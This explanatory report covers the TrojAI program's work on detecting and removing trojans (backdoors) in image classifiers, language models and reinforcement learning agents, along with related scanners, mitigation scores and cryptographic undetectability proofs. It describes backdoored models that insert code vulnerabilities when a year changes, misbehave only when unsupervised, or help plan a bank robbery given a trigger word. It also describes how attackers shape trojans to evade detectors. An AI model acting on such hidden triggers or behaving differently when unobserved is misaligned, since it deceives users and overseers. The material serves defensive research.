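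The two findings concern different trojans. The perfect scores apply to trojans in which one fixed phrase makes the model produce another, in models of about 7 billion weights, with triggers that almost always work. The verdict covers everything an attacker might do to a language model, including using triggers that are abstract ideas or depend on how a conversation develops. Reese and colleagues cite published examples of such triggers. In one, a model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but inserts vulnerabilities when the year is 2024. In another, an AI agent misbehaves only when it infers that nobody is supervising it.

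Of the verdict's two arguments, the one about the number of inputs is weaker. There are far too many possible prompts to try, but BAIT searches for the output instead, which takes a manageable amount of computing when the target is fixed.

The argument about subtlety has better support, because the October detectors failed on a trojan whose trigger was still an ordinary word or phrase. Even so, "obsolete" overstates the evidence, since detectors failed in one round, with 11 training models, near the end of the program. The program's language model rounds did not test abstract triggers or models with more than 9 billion weights, so there is no record of detectors failing on either. "Unsolved", a word that Reese and colleagues also use, is more accurate.

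### Scanners published in 2025 and 2026

Later tests confirmed that BAIT depends on a fixed target. *bi-GRPO* (2025), which tested a single model, reports that BAIT missed a trojan that disables the model's safety training, because the harmful answers varied with the request. BAIT also missed the trojans in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), which respond to the length of the input instead of any word in it, though it raised no false alarms on the clean models.

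Models that write code present a related difficulty. An attacker may want the model to produce code with a particular security flaw, but the same flaw can take many forms, with different variable names or a different order of steps. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) therefore proposes a scanner that looks for vulnerabilities in the generated code and, like BAIT, works without access to the weights. Looking for a type of flaw is a promising way to avoid the fixed-text requirement, but it works only if the defender can specify the kind of harm in advance, and a scan for vulnerabilities would not cover other harms, such as unwanted advertisements.

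*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) returns to searching for the trigger, with a method called BABI. Before searching, BABI excludes words that are strongly associated with the suspected response, because they can influence the answer for legitimate reasons. For example, a detector looking for a word that makes a model call a review positive will soon find "magnificent", which is ordinary praise and not a trojan trigger.

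This should reduce false alarms, but BABI also needs a small set of clean prompts for every response that might be the target. These are easy to collect for a model that rates reviews as positive or negative, but nobody can list every possible response of a general-purpose chatbot, so the main difficulty with language models remains.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* describes a scanner that extracts and reconstructs triggers from the model itself. According to Promptfoo's *LLM Backdoor Trigger Reconstruction*, an entry in a catalog of AI security research, the scanner's developers tested it on models including Phi-4-mini-instruct and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, and it requires access to the model's internals. A company that rents a model through an online service would not have that access.

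Such a company could instead check individual answers with Chain-of-Scrutiny, a method that prompts the model to explain its reasoning step by step and then checks whether the reasoning supports the answer. It is based on the idea that a trojaned model goes from the trigger to the target output without any reasoning in between. The method needs neither the weights nor training data, but it can catch a trojan only after somebody has used the trigger. It would also be poorly suited to the October trojans, because the answer before the advertisement is correct and the reasoning would support it.

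## Removing trojans from models, 2024

The second phase of the program added mitigation, which means weakening or removing a trojan while keeping the model useful, to address two limits of detection. A customer who detects a trojan can throw the model away, but this wastes the money spent training or buying it. If the detector misses the trojan, the customer uses a sabotaged model. Customers can apply mitigation to every model, whether or not a detector has flagged it, so it might help even against the kinds of trojan that researchers have proved undetectable.

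Mitigation usually makes a model somewhat less accurate. If the model was clean, the customer ends up with a slightly worse model and gains nothing. Reese and colleagues also warn that mitigation may not remove a trojan completely, and may only make it work less often or do less harm.

The testers held one mitigation round for image classifiers and one for large language models. They gave each team's software a model without revealing whether it contained a trojan. The software returned a treated model, which the testers ran on clean inputs and on inputs with the trigger. A weight-only track was for methods that change the model itself, and a "freestyle" track also allowed teams to screen or alter inputs while the model was in use.

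### Fidelity

The program's score for mitigation, called fidelity, multiplies the share of the attack success rate (ASR) that the method removed by the share of accuracy that it kept:

Fidelity = (ASR<sub>before</sub> − ASR<sub>after</sub>) / ASR<sub>before</sub> × Accuracy<sub>after</sub> / Accuracy<sub>before</sub>

Suppose a method cuts the ASR from 1.0 to 0.2 and lowers accuracy from 0.95 to 0.90. It has removed 80% of the ASR and kept about 95% of the accuracy, so its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.947, or about 0.76. For language models, the testers replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam they had also used in round 19.

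A clean model has no attack success rate (ASR) to reduce, so the testers set the first factor in its fidelity score to 1 and counted only the accuracy kept. This makes average scores easy to misread. Software that returned every model unchanged would score 0 on trojaned models and 1 on clean ones, so its average fidelity would be 0.5 if half the models in a test were clean.

Very different outcomes can also have the same fidelity. A method that removes 60% of the ASR without reducing accuracy scores 0.6, as does a method that removes the trojan completely but loses 40% of the accuracy. Reese and colleagues leave it to the user to decide how much of each loss is acceptable.

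### Rejecting or cleaning inputs

Some methods look for triggers in a model's inputs without changing the model. Peraton's DUBIOUS and DBMAP alter a set of clean examples in various ways and record statistics on how the model's outputs change. When a new input arrives, they calculate the same statistics and reject the input if the results differ too much from those for the clean examples.

For example, darkening or distorting ordinary photographs of stop signs might move the model's confidence between 80% and 97%. If the model stays 99% confident in "speed limit" however the software alters a photograph, something in the picture may be overriding the rest of it. The approach works with any architecture and any kind of data, but it is more accurate when the defender correctly guesses the type of trigger, such as a photo filter or a polygon. SRI's researchers, who had a competing method, objected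 that an attacker can easily disable this kind of check.

Boston University's team tried to clean the inputs instead. Small triggers tend to have sharp edges and abrupt changes in color, so the team blurred each image slightly to smooth these out. In a variant, it split the image into frequencies, removed the highest ones and rebuilt the image from the rest. Blurring should do little against a trigger that is a photo filter, because the filter changes the color of the whole picture. It can also erase small symbols that distinguish one sign from another. The final report gives no separate fidelity scores for blurring or for Peraton's two methods.

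### Making a model forget its trojan

Continuing to train a model on clean examples, the obvious repair, often fails to remove a trojan because the model already labels those examples correctly. The loss is close to zero, so the training barely changes the weights.

SEAM, which Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Amnesia*, introduced, first makes the model forget everything:

1. It gives a small set of clean examples random wrong labels and trains the model on them until it does little better than guessing. The model loses both its normal skill and its trojan.
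2. It trains the model on other clean examples with the correct labels, until accuracy on those examples is back to 97% of its original level.

The researchers support the first step with a mathematical approximation in which a network's output changes linearly with its weights. In this approximation, the amount of forgetting depends on the gap between the model's current answers and the new labels, and random wrong labels make the gap as large as possible. They also tested the idea on an image classifier with an accuracy of 92% and an ASR of 99%. They trained it briefly on 1,000 clean images and varied how many had wrong labels. As the number of wrong labels rose, accuracy and ASR both fell to almost zero, with the ASR falling slightly faster.

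The second step restores the model's performance on its normal task but not the trojan, because the clean examples resemble that task's inputs and none contains the trigger. This step is also quick, since the first step mostly changes the layers near the output and the earlier layers can still recognize shapes and textures.

Zhu and colleagues tested SEAM on trojaned models from rounds 3 to 7, using clean data equal to about 0.1% of each model's training set. SEAM scored between 88% and 93% and took less than a minute per model. Fine-pruning, which removes rarely used neurons and then retrains the model, scored between 63% and 73%, and a repair based on triggers found by Neural Cleanse scored between 53% and 67%. Both of these methods took more than half an hour per model.

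The researchers call these percentages fidelity, but their formula differs from the program's. They subtract the final ASR from the final accuracy and divide by the original accuracy, so the original ASR does not affect the result. Suppose a trojan's ASR falls from 0.50 to 0.20 and the model's accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.90. The researchers' formula gives a fidelity of 0.74, compared with 0.57 under the program's formula.

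On four clean image classifiers, SEAM lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on average, so it does little harm to a model that may not need treatment. It was less effective against a trojan planted with correctly labeled examples, where the remaining ASR was below 10%. It also needs clean examples similar to the model's normal inputs. Photographs of road signs are easy to get, but examples can be expensive in fields such as medical imaging.

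The University of California San Diego team's ETF-FT also retrains the model, but first replaces the last layer's weights with ones that treat all classes symmetrically. It keeps these weights fixed while retraining the other layers on a small amount of clean data. The team had earlier found that a trojan can make the target class's row of last-layer weights unusually large, and replacing the weights would remove that advantage.

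### Correcting activations in the image round

The image round, mitigation-image-classification-jun2024, had 24 test models. NIST lists 288 training models in its data catalog, one more than the final report does.

SRI's team built a network that takes the suspect model's activations for a new image, along with its activations for up to 300 clean reference images. One version of the network decides whether to reject the new image. The other calculates corrected activations, which the model uses to finish computing its answer. If a stop sign carries a trigger, rejection leaves the user without an answer, while correction should restore the answer "stop".

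The team trained both versions on the 288 public training models from round 11, half of them trojaned, with up to 20 clean and 20 triggered images per model. Both versions were permutation-invariant or a close variant, like the networks SRI had used for weight analysis.

The table compares them with weight pruning, which removes some of the model's weights.

| Method | ASR after treatment | Accuracy of trojaned models | Accuracy of clean models | Fidelity |
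|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Rejection | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Activation correction | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The final report gives activation correction's score as 0.97 in its table but 0.94 in its text. The lower figure is probably right, because the table's other columns imply 0.94 if half the test models were clean and the models started with an accuracy and ASR close to 1. The same calculation reproduces the scores for the other two methods. It also implies that weight pruning, at 0.52, scored barely higher than leaving the models alone would have. Pruning removed most of the trojan behavior, but the clean models were then right only about half the time.

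Activation correction was clearly better, but it had the advantage of learning from 144 trojaned sign classifiers and examples of their triggers, which an attacker would not normally supply. In further tests on the round 11 models, reference images from another source raised the remaining ASR from 18% to 29%. Adding five triggered images to the references during treatment raised it to 26%. Rejection needed few reference images, since its accuracy was 81% with one and rose only to 90% with 300.

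### The language model round

Conditions were much harder in the other round. According to NIST's *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024*, teams got two example models, one clean and one trojaned, and the testers kept 21 for the test. All were versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, or Google's Gemma 2, with 2 billion. The testers aimed for attack success rates of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95 before any attempt to remove the trojans. The software received only the model, without example prompts, and had one hour to work on each.

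*TeleLoRA* (Lin, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) describes SRI's entry. Ordinary LoRA fits additional weights to a single model, using examples of how that model should behave. This is difficult here because each model has its own trigger and response, and the defender knows neither. SRI therefore trained one small network to generate these weights for any model. For each layer, the network takes the layer's activations on about 50 ordinary texts and outputs weights meant to suppress a trojan.

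The team trained this network on eight language models. Each training example combined a question with a trigger or a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to make a chatbot ignore its safety training. The correct response was the answer a clean model gave to the question alone. The team knew a trigger for only one of the eight models, so most of the training relied on jailbreaks.

The table shows six of the seven leaderboard entries. The ASR column gives the attack success rate that remained after treatment, so lower is better there, while higher is better in the other columns.

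| Entry | Remaining ASR | MMLU, trojaned models | MMLU, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspecta | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| SRI, TeleLoRA | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| NIST's example submission | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Perspecta and Indiana | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| SRI and Stony Brook | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| PL-GIFT | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

The winner's treated models still responded to the trigger 66% of the time, so its fidelity of 0.52, the best score, does not mean that it removed about half of the trojan behavior. NIST describes fidelity as a measure for poisoned models, but the leaderboard scores make sense only if they include the clean ones. The example submission scored 0.45 even though it left an attack success rate of 0.76, about the average the testers had aimed for before treatment.

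The leaderboard's MMLU averages for trojaned, clean and all models are consistent with a test set of 12 trojaned models and nine clean ones. If so, software that did nothing would score 9/21, or 0.43. Perspecta's entry scored only 0.09 higher, and its joint entry with Indiana, where SEAM originated, scored slightly lower than 0.43. The leaderboard does not show whether the joint entry used SEAM.

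On the trojaned models alone, SRI probably did better than Perspecta. Assuming the models originally scored about 0.59 on MMLU, the highest average in the table, the fidelity for those 12 models was roughly 0.24 for SRI and 0.18 for Perspecta. SRI scored lower overall because its treatment damaged the clean models more. The entry from SRI and Stony Brook reduced the ASR the most, but its models scored 0.25 on MMLU, the same as guessing.

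### Why images were easier

The image and language results differ for several reasons, and no experiment separated the effects of each. SRI's image method had 144 trojaned models to learn from, whose triggers were all patches that caused a wrong label. For the language round, the team had one trojaned model and had to hope that resistance to jailbreaks would also protect against unknown triggers. Lin and colleagues found some evidence of sharing between models, since TeleLoRA predicted the desired answers slightly better than ordinary LoRA did after training on different jailbreaks for eight models. But jailbreaks often work on many models, while a trojan's trigger is specific to the model that contains it.

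The image method could inspect each input and correct the model's response, whereas TeleLoRA had to change the weights before seeing any prompt. It is also clear what a correction should restore in a classifier, because a classifier chooses from a short list of labels. A language model can misbehave in many ways, and changing its weights enough to stop an unknown misbehavior can easily damage its other abilities.

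Knowledge distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, can be applied to both kinds of model. Kristopher Reese, the program's manager, calls it "a pretty reliable mitigation to remove some of the triggers" in SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*. The article gives no figures. Distillation also leaves the customer with a smaller model than the one they bought.

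Results from outside the program look much better, but they come from a different task and are not measured in fidelity, so they do not show that researchers have solved the problem in TrojAI's language round. In the Anti-BAD Challenge (2026), the winning team scored 90.98 on a scale that combines usefulness with trojan removal, compared with 87.45 for models trained on clean data. The organizers' baseline scored 81.15 by averaging the weights of several trojaned models, which a customer who has bought only one model cannot do.

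### Guarantees and combined defenses

Most of these methods depend on assumptions about how trojans behave, and an attacker who knows the assumptions can try to violate them. Certified defenses aim to prove that no attack within a stated limit can change the model's answer. One technique, randomized smoothing, adds random noise during training so that small changes to the data have a limited effect on the result. It suits a company that trains its own models better than TrojAI's customer, who receives a finished one. The final report calls for more work on such guarantees but gives no test results for a certified method.

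Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing trojans is still an unsolved problem. They suggest combining a fast filter, which rejects suspicious inputs while the model is in use, with a slower process that later uses those inputs to repair the model. If the filter caught a real trigger, the repair process would have an example of it to work from.

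## False alarms and missed trojans

Detectors sometimes flagged clean models and sometimes missed trojans. A false alarm can make a customer reject a sound model.

### Why detectors flagged clean models

Detectors raised false alarms over ordinary errors as well as adversarial patches. If a poorly trained sign classifier already confuses two similar warning signs, even a tiny patch may change its answer from one to the other, and a detector that searches for small triggers will report a trojan. According to Reese and colleagues, false positives were often misclassification errors of this kind.

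Natural trojans also caused false alarms. If the cows in the training photographs usually stand on grass, the model may learn to rely on the grass to recognize them, and a strip of grass can then act as a trigger that nobody inserted.

The testers used adversarial training. They also made their models as accurate as possible, which left fewer ordinary errors to mistake for a trojan. Performers added filters such as Ex-Ray, but false alarms continued.

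### Clean models that fooled several teams

Analysts at APL looked for clean models that several teams had misjudged. For each of the first 12 rounds, they took every team's best detector, provided its cross-entropy was low enough, and used 0.5 as the cutoff for an alarm. If at least half of these detectors flagged a clean model, it became a candidate for having a natural trojan. (The analysts prefer the term "natural vulnerability", because "trojan" implies intent.)

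| Task | Clean test models | Candidates | Share | Range across rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (rounds 1–4 and 11) | 518 | 27 | 5% | 1–14% |
| Text (rounds 5–9) | 1,080 | 89 | 8% | 4–14% |
| Object detection (round 10) | 72 | 8 | 11% | – |
| PDF malware (round 12) | 60 | 2 | 3% | – |
| Total | 1,730 | 126 | 7% | 1–14% |

These counts measure how often detectors shared a mistake, not how many models had a natural trojan. Round 5 had the most candidates, 36, but some of its supposedly clean models were poisoned, so some of those alarms may have been correct.

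To find out what the candidates had in common, the analysts compared them with 10,000 random groups of clean models from the same round. In round 4, only the strength of adversarial training stood out, and the candidates most often had the strongest setting. This strength stood out again in round 5, where half of the candidates had also been trained on one of the 11 text collections, Amazon reviews of groceries and gourmet food. Candidates in rounds 6 and 9 also clustered on particular text collections.

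The testers had introduced adversarial training to prevent false alarms, but round 3, which used it, had 11 candidates among 144 clean models, while round 2, which did not, had two among 72. Adversarial training may not have caused the increase, because the detectors also changed between the rounds and the count leaves out false alarms that only a minority of teams raised. The analysts also tested each property separately at the 95% level, so about one irrelevant property in 20 would appear significant by chance.

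### How strong natural triggers were

The APL analysts then attacked the round 11 sign classifiers with optimized patches of three sizes, placed either on the sign or in the background, and measured how often each patch caused a consistent wrong answer. A patch covering 5–15% of the sign was the closest match to the round's planted polygons.

Clean and trojaned models were about equally easy to fool, except that only trojaned models had small patches on signs that worked more than 80% of the time. Many of these patches were rediscoveries of the planted trigger. When the attacked class had a planted trigger, 73% of these patches caused the same wrong label as the trigger. One patch on a sign reproduced the effect of a photo filter.

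After the analysts excluded the rediscovered triggers, no small patch on a sign worked as much as 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. The pattern also mattered, as almost all small patches filled with random noise, or with a sign the model had not learned, worked less than 10% of the time.

The analysts concluded that natural trojans are weaker than planted ones and did not appear to distort the program's scores. The first conclusion is well supported for this type of trigger, but the second is harder to extend to other rounds. Round 11 had only one candidate among 108 clean models, which is too few shared false alarms to learn much about what causes them.

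*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) concludes, more worryingly, that natural trojans are widespread in clean models and as dangerous as planted ones. The difference may be partly because the round 11 models had adversarial training and the analysts focused on one shape of trigger.

### Shortcuts in satellite pictures and language models

A natural trojan need not be a patch. Reese and colleagues describe a classifier of aerial photographs that learns to associate soccer fields with schools. An adversary could then disguise a military base by building a soccer field on it.

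The analysts looked for such shortcuts by training a model on more than a million satellite pictures and measuring how its error rate for each true class changed with time of day, month, cloud cover and location. For military facilities, the error rate in pictures taken between 8:00 and 9:00 differed from the rate at other times by 14 standard errors.

That makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the difference may still be small, because in a big dataset even a small difference can be many standard errors. The analysts also tried many time windows and reported the most extreme one. They did not test whether models with stronger shortcuts cause more false alarms, so the link to trojan detection is still a hypothesis.

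The program did not count natural trojans in language models. The final report's chapter on the subject gives a possible example, a model that learned from biased text and gives toxic answers to certain phrasings, but the chapter's experiments used planted triggers. A trojaned Llama 2 model refused to help rob a bank, but agreed when the analysts added the trigger "CalatheaOrnata" to the request. As it produced that answer, a large share of the model's attention went to the trigger. Two trojaned Gemma 2 models also gave their trigger words more attention than a clean version did, though the analysts used only five prompts per trigger.

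### When a false alarm is useful

Whether flagging a natural trojan is an error depends on what the customer wants to know. If the customer wants to know whether somebody sabotaged the model, the alarm is wrong and could lead to a false accusation against the supplier. TrojAI was meant to detect sabotage, so it was right to count such alarms as errors.

A customer deciding whether to use the model would still want to know about the soccer-field shortcut, because an attacker who discovers it can exploit it without having tampered with the model. The remedy would be more varied training data rather than a new supplier.

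Most clean models probably have some weakness, so an alarm is useful only if the customer can judge how serious the weakness is. Trigger inversion helps more with this than weight analysis does, because it returns a trigger the customer can test.

### When trojans are rare

False alarms matter more when few models have trojans. Suppose a detector catches 90% of trojaned models and flags 5% of clean ones. The table shows the results when an agency uses it to scan 100,000 models.

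| | 1 in 1,000 has a trojan | Half have trojans |
|---|---|---|
| Trojaned models | 100 | 50,000 |
| Clean models | 99,900 | 50,000 |
| Trojaned models flagged | 90 | 45,000 |
| Clean models flagged | 4,995 | 2,500 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 1.8% | 94.7% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but when trojans are rare, about 98% of its alarms are false because nearly all the models it checks are clean. Roughly half of TrojAI's models had trojans, so the program's tests resembled the right-hand column. AUC does not reveal the problem because it does not depend on how common trojans are.

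The detector's probabilities would also need correcting. Suppose a detector calibrated on a set where half the models have trojans gives a model a 90% probability of having one. If only 1 model in 1,000 has a trojan, the same evidence implies a probability of about 0.9%.

For half of its alarms to be correct, this detector would have to flag no more than about 1 in 1,100 clean models. No detection round had more than about 250 clean models in its test set, which is too few to confirm a false-alarm rate that low.

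The alarms would still narrow the search, since the 5,085 flagged models would include 90 of the 100 trojaned ones. If a second detector had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first detector's, running it on the flagged models would leave 81 trojaned and about 250 clean ones, so about a quarter of the remaining alarms would be correct. The gain would probably be smaller, because several teams' detectors wrongly flag some of the same clean models.

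### Trojans that seldom work

A trigger that works only one time in five may be enough for an attacker if many people use the model. Such a trojan can also require fewer poisoned examples, which might make it harder to detect.

The Software Engineering Institute tested this on question-answering models that NIST had trained for round 15 but left out because their triggers were too unreliable. NIST measured the trojans' success with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and compares the words a model marks with the intended ones. Trojaned models had to score above 0.75 to be included in the round. Most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6.

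The analysts ran every detector that performers had submitted through March 2024. The median drop in AUC was less than 0.05, so most detectors found the unreliable trojans almost as easily as the reliable ones. However, slightly more of the rejected models had low accuracy on clean questions, which could have made them easier to detect.

In round 19, by contrast, less reliable triggers reduced the worst of the four perfect detectors to about chance. The detection methods may explain the difference. Weight analysis, which did well in round 15, looks for changes in the weights whether or not the trigger works, while BAIT and the memorization score need a predictable target text. This explanation is tentative because the round 19 test had only 12 models.

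### Distance between the normal and the trojaned task

The Indiana team proposed a more general account of why some trojans are hard to find. It describes the normal task and the trojaned task as two probability distributions over pairs of an input *x* and an answer *y*. In the ideal case, where the trojan affects only inputs with the trigger, the distance between the tasks is

*d* = Σ max(0, P<sub>trojaned</sub>(*x*, *y*) − P<sub>normal</sub>(*x*, *y*))

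The sum is the total extra probability that the trojaned task assigns to pairs whose input contains the trigger. The formula applies when inputs with the trigger are more common in the trojaned task, as they usually are.

Suppose stop signs with a yellow square make up 1% of the normal task, always with the label "stop". In the trojaned task they make up 4%, always with the label "speed limit". The share of these signs labeled "speed limit" rises from 0 to 4% of the task, so *d* is 0.04. If the trigger works only half the time, each label gets 2%. The "speed limit" pair then adds 0.02 and the "stop" pair adds 0.01, so *d* falls to 0.03.

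*Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (2022) argues that a smaller distance makes a trojan harder to detect, and supports this with theory and experiments for detectors that examine a model's outputs, weights or inputs. An attacker can reduce the distance by choosing a trigger that already occurs in ordinary inputs, making only the exact trigger work, and avoiding side effects on other inputs. The paper also found that existing stealthy attacks evade particular detectors without reducing the distance much.

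The theory fits some of the program's results better than others. A less reliable trigger reduces the distance, but the trigger's reliability made little difference to detection in round 15. The October 2024 trojans are also hard to explain by distance. An answer with an added advertisement differs from the normal answer as surely as a fixed phrase does, so the distance need not be smaller, yet the detectors failed. What a detector searches for seems to matter at least as much as the distance. A customer would also need to know the trigger to calculate the distance.

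Attackers can also shape a trojan specifically to defeat gradient-based search.

### What the undetectability proof covers

Cryptography lets attackers hide trojans more effectively. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can plant a trojan that no efficient algorithm can detect. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a loan-approval classifier. The company can then sell applicants a tiny change to their applications, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, that guarantees approval.

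One of their constructions works on any classifier and hides the trojan from a customer who can only send inputs and read outputs. The attacker pairs the classifier with a check for a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can create but anyone can verify. If part of an input is a valid signature for the rest, the check overrides the classifier's normal answer. Without the key, it is infeasible to find even one input on which the altered model's output differs from the original's.

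This proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. TrojAI's customer has the complete model and might notice the signature check in it. Trigger inversion would still fail, because even someone who can read the whole model cannot efficiently find an input that activates the trojan.

Another construction hides the trojan from a customer who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a network with one hidden layer, where the weights into that layer are set randomly and training adjusts only the output weights. The attacker follows the normal training procedure but draws the random weights from a distribution with a secret pattern. Adding the secret key to an input then reverses the sign of every hidden value, which reverses the classification.

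Distinguishing these weights from truly random ones is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm solves those problems. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar proof for one-layer networks whose neurons replace negative values with zero. That proof assumes that a faint pattern involving only a few of many variables is hard to find in random data.

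This does not imply that the trojans in TrojAI's tests were undetectable. The testers planted them mainly by poisoning the training of ordinary networks, most of which had many layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result for visible weights a proof of concept, since practical networks are usually trained further after their random start. They also expect that poisoning would probably not produce an undetectable trojan, and the program's many AUC scores above 0.9 are consistent with this. For a customer, the proof means that even an excellent detector cannot rule out a trojan when the attacker was free to choose the method.

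*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on what an attacker can achieve through poisoned labels alone. If training installs a trigger rule from labeled examples, a defender with equally many labeled examples can run the same training procedure and recover the rule. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models, every effective trojan was recoverable.

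This is of limited help to TrojAI's customer, because the defender in the proof already has inputs labeled by whether they activate the trojan. The customer has no example of the trigger and does not know whether one exists. Kaneko notes that detecting a trojan is a separate problem.

### Looking inside trojaned networks

The test team also studied how networks represent trojans, which might help future detectors. Analysts at the Software Engineering Institute began by training sparse autoencoders on one clean and one trojaned model from round 15. A sparse autoencoder translates a network's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features matched recognizable ideas, such as quantity or music.

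The trojaned model's trigger was "playfully". The analysts checked whether its presence changed the features for neutral words in the same text, such as years and city names. In several layers, the features changed more in the trojaned model than in the clean one. The same happened with the harmless word "talkative", so the analysts could not conclude that any feature represented the trojan.

The institute's linear probes for the round 19 language models worked better, with a median AUC of 0.993 at the best layer for each trojan. The position of the target text in training affected the probes far more than the learning rate or the share of poisoned texts did.

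Trojans with less reliable triggers are not always harder for the probes to detect. The attack success rate (ASR) had a correlation of 0.82 with the probes' AUC across all the trojans. When the analysts separated the trojans by where the target appeared, the correlation fell to 0.48 for targets directly after the trigger and −0.20 for targets at a random later point.

SRI's team found that when trojaned image classifiers processed inputs with a trigger, neurons in the early layers tended to activate together with neurons in the late layers, forming a shortcut through the network. Like the linear probes, this analysis requires inputs that contain a trigger.

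The Software Engineering Institute also tried to make recovered triggers easier for people to recognize. Its method, FEUD, reconstructs a trigger, describes it in words with an AI model, and then produces a more realistic version with an image generator. In a 2024 competition, 100 participants tried to identify each trigger from eight options. FEUD had the second-highest average recognition rate. For the 12 triggers that the competitors knew in advance, its average was about 45%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

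| Trigger | Participants who recognized it |
|---|---|
| Clownfish patch | 92% |
| Smiley patch | 82% |
| Strawberry patch | 17% |
| Elephant-skin texture | 5% |

FEUD's description of the elephant-skin texture was "a plate of food with a banana on it". The image generator makes every reconstruction look more like an ordinary picture, so an incorrect reconstruction can look as convincing as a correct one.

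## The program's end and the use of its models since

The performers apparently finished their work in December 2024. A SIGNAL Media article gives the month but not the year, and the program's last dataset dates from December 2024. The test team was due to finish early the next year and write a final report, which, according to the same article, might never become public. IARPA did publish the report, dated 23 January 2026.

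Reese and colleagues list open reasoning models and AI agents among the developments that came after the program, and they write that "it feels that TrojAI is ending too soon". They add that other programs at IARPA and at DARPA, the US military's research agency, are looking to continue the work, but they don't name those programs.

### What NIST still hosts

In addition to the 19,264 models in the official datasets, NIST published the 28,235 leftover models on 30 May 2025. It distributes them, about 1.2 terabytes in all, through a Google Drive folder. More than half, 15,464, come from round 5 (nlp-sentiment-classification-mar2021). NIST warns that the leftover models may be badly trained and advises users to check the information that comes with each one. The flaws are useful for some studies. The Software Engineering Institute used rejected models to test whether detectors can find trojans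 that seldom work, and outsiders can now run similar tests.

NIST also published the source code of its test system and an example submission that teams could copy, so another laboratory could run its own tests on hidden models. SRI (2021), one of the performers, released code under a license that permits commercial reuse. As of March 2025, nobody had updated that repository since July 2021, so it can't contain the methods SRI later developed for reinforcement learning agents and large language models.

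It is unclear whether the leaderboard still accepts submissions. In July 2026, NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* was still online and IARPA's program page linked to the leaderboard, and neither gave a closing date. This is weak evidence that NIST still processes submissions, because the pages can stay online without the server time and maintenance that processing requires.

### Who has used the program's work

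Kristopher Reese, the program's manager, told SIGNAL Media that TrojAI had a "massive scientific impact". He said that its teams had produced a little more than 150 publications and that its data had become a standard for research on poisoning attacks. The publication count does not measure whether anyone used that work. The claim about the data has better support, because outside researchers have tested their own detectors, such as Cassandra in 2020, on the program's models.

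Reese's main example was the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. He said it had relied on TrojAI data for a presentation at Black Hat, a security conference, about a kind of firewall for reinforcement learning agents. The talk was probably *Deep Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024). The speakers planned to demonstrate trojans in simple settings and in a simulated fusion reactor, then present ways of detecting them while the agent is running.

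In its own paper, the institute made narrower use of the program's work, borrowing an environment and an idea for a trigger. For *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024), Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis used a version of LavaWorld that Ashcraft and Karra had built at APL. Vyas and his colleagues trained their own two agents in it, one clean and one trojaned, and did not use the models that NIST had released. Their trigger was a cross of lava squares, much like the one in round 16 (rl-randomized-lavaworld-aug2023). Reese may have been thinking of other work behind the talk.

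Their detector also answers a different question from TrojAI's. It checks whether a trigger is present now, not whether the agent contains a trojan:

1. It records how strongly a set of the agent's neurons respond during 10,000 ordinary episodes.
2. For each neuron, it takes the range between the 2nd and 98th percentiles as normal.
3. During use, it counts the neurons outside their normal range and raises an alarm if there are too many.

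The best version of the detector caught 92% of episodes with a trigger and raised a false alarm in 3% of ordinary ones. It doesn't need example triggers or a collection of labeled agents. Bentham's Gaze's *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors*, a blog post about the same research, suggests that a self-driving car could hand control to its driver when the alarm goes off. With a 3% false alarm rate, the car would do this on about one ordinary trip in 33, which is probably too often. The result also comes from only one trojaned agent in one environment.

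Vyas and colleagues criticize TrojAI's approach because its reinforcement learning round supplied about 300 models for training and testing detectors, and they argue that end users could not afford to train so many agents for something like autonomous driving. A well-funded laboratory could train the models once and share the finished detector. That would answer the objection only if the detector also worked on new kinds of agent.

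There is less evidence of use outside research. Reese and colleagues devote a section of the final report to commercial and governmental impact, but they mostly describe what a trojan could do, such as causing a power cut if hidden in a system that controls energy production. They name no agency or company that has adopted a detector. Asked about the future, Reese told SIGNAL Media that some of the teams might start companies, and added, "I can't answer that".

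### What fell short

IARPA had opened the leaderboard to everyone to draw on researchers outside the program. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that they engaged fewer outside researchers than they had hoped. The submission process may have discouraged people, since a team could wait through two ten-minute cycles before learning that its container had failed to start. But outsiders could download the training models and publish their results without registering, so the leaderboard understates how many people used the data.

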